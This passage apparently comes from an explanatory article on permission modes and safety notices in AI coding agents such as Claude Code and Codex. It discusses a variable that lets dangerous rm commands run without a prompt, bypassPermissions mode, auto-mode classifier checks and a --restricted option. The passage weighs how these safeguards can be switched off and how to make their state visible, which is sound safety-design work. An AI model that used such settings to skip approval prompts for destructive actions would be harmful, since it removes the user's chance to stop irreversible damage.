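Claude Code does something similar for the variable that removes its last prompt before dangerous deletions. At startup it reports either that the variable is set, "so dangerous rm commands can run without a prompt", or that it "has no effect in this session". This is more useful than showing the variable's value, because several other settings can cancel its effect. But Anthropic warns that a missing line doesn't prove the prompt is on, since an app built with the Agent SDK may not display the line. A safer design would always show the state, so that a missing line would indicate a problem.

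Users also need to know about changes they didn't make. When an administrator's setting ends auto mode in a running session, Claude Code displays "auto mode disabled by settings". On 3 November Anthropic added a notice to its desktop app for sessions in which the organization's remote settings have not loaded, and another for when they load. It also added a notice for when auto mode's check returns no result for a helper's action. Previously nothing appeared in the main view.

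Users would start to ignore the notices if there were too many, as happened with the 97 emails at Knight. One way to limit them is to interrupt users only when a restriction loosens without their asking, and to log other changes. Nobody seems to have tested such displays on people using agents, so the case for them rests on the aviation research.

### Would fewer modes help?

Removing modes gives users less to remember, but removing flags from the safety decision does more to reduce the number of combinations, and most users would never notice the change. With six modes and 20 on-off flags, removing two modes cuts the combinations by a third, while removing two flags from the decision cuts them by three-quarters.

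Removing a mode could also make users less safe, because intermediate modes help keep people away from the extremes. If auto mode is unavailable, someone who wants few interruptions may choose bypassPermissions, as Gusto's engineers were starting to do. Users without plan mode may have to rely on an instruction instead.

A better compromise is to let modes set how often the program prompts for approval, and to keep the most important limits where a mode can't change them. Codex partly does this by separating its approval policy from its sandbox. In Claude Code, a user can start a session with the `--restricted` option, which makes bypassPermissions unavailable and stops the classifier from approving changes to protected files. The user can still choose among the other modes, but a mistake about which one is on can do less damage.
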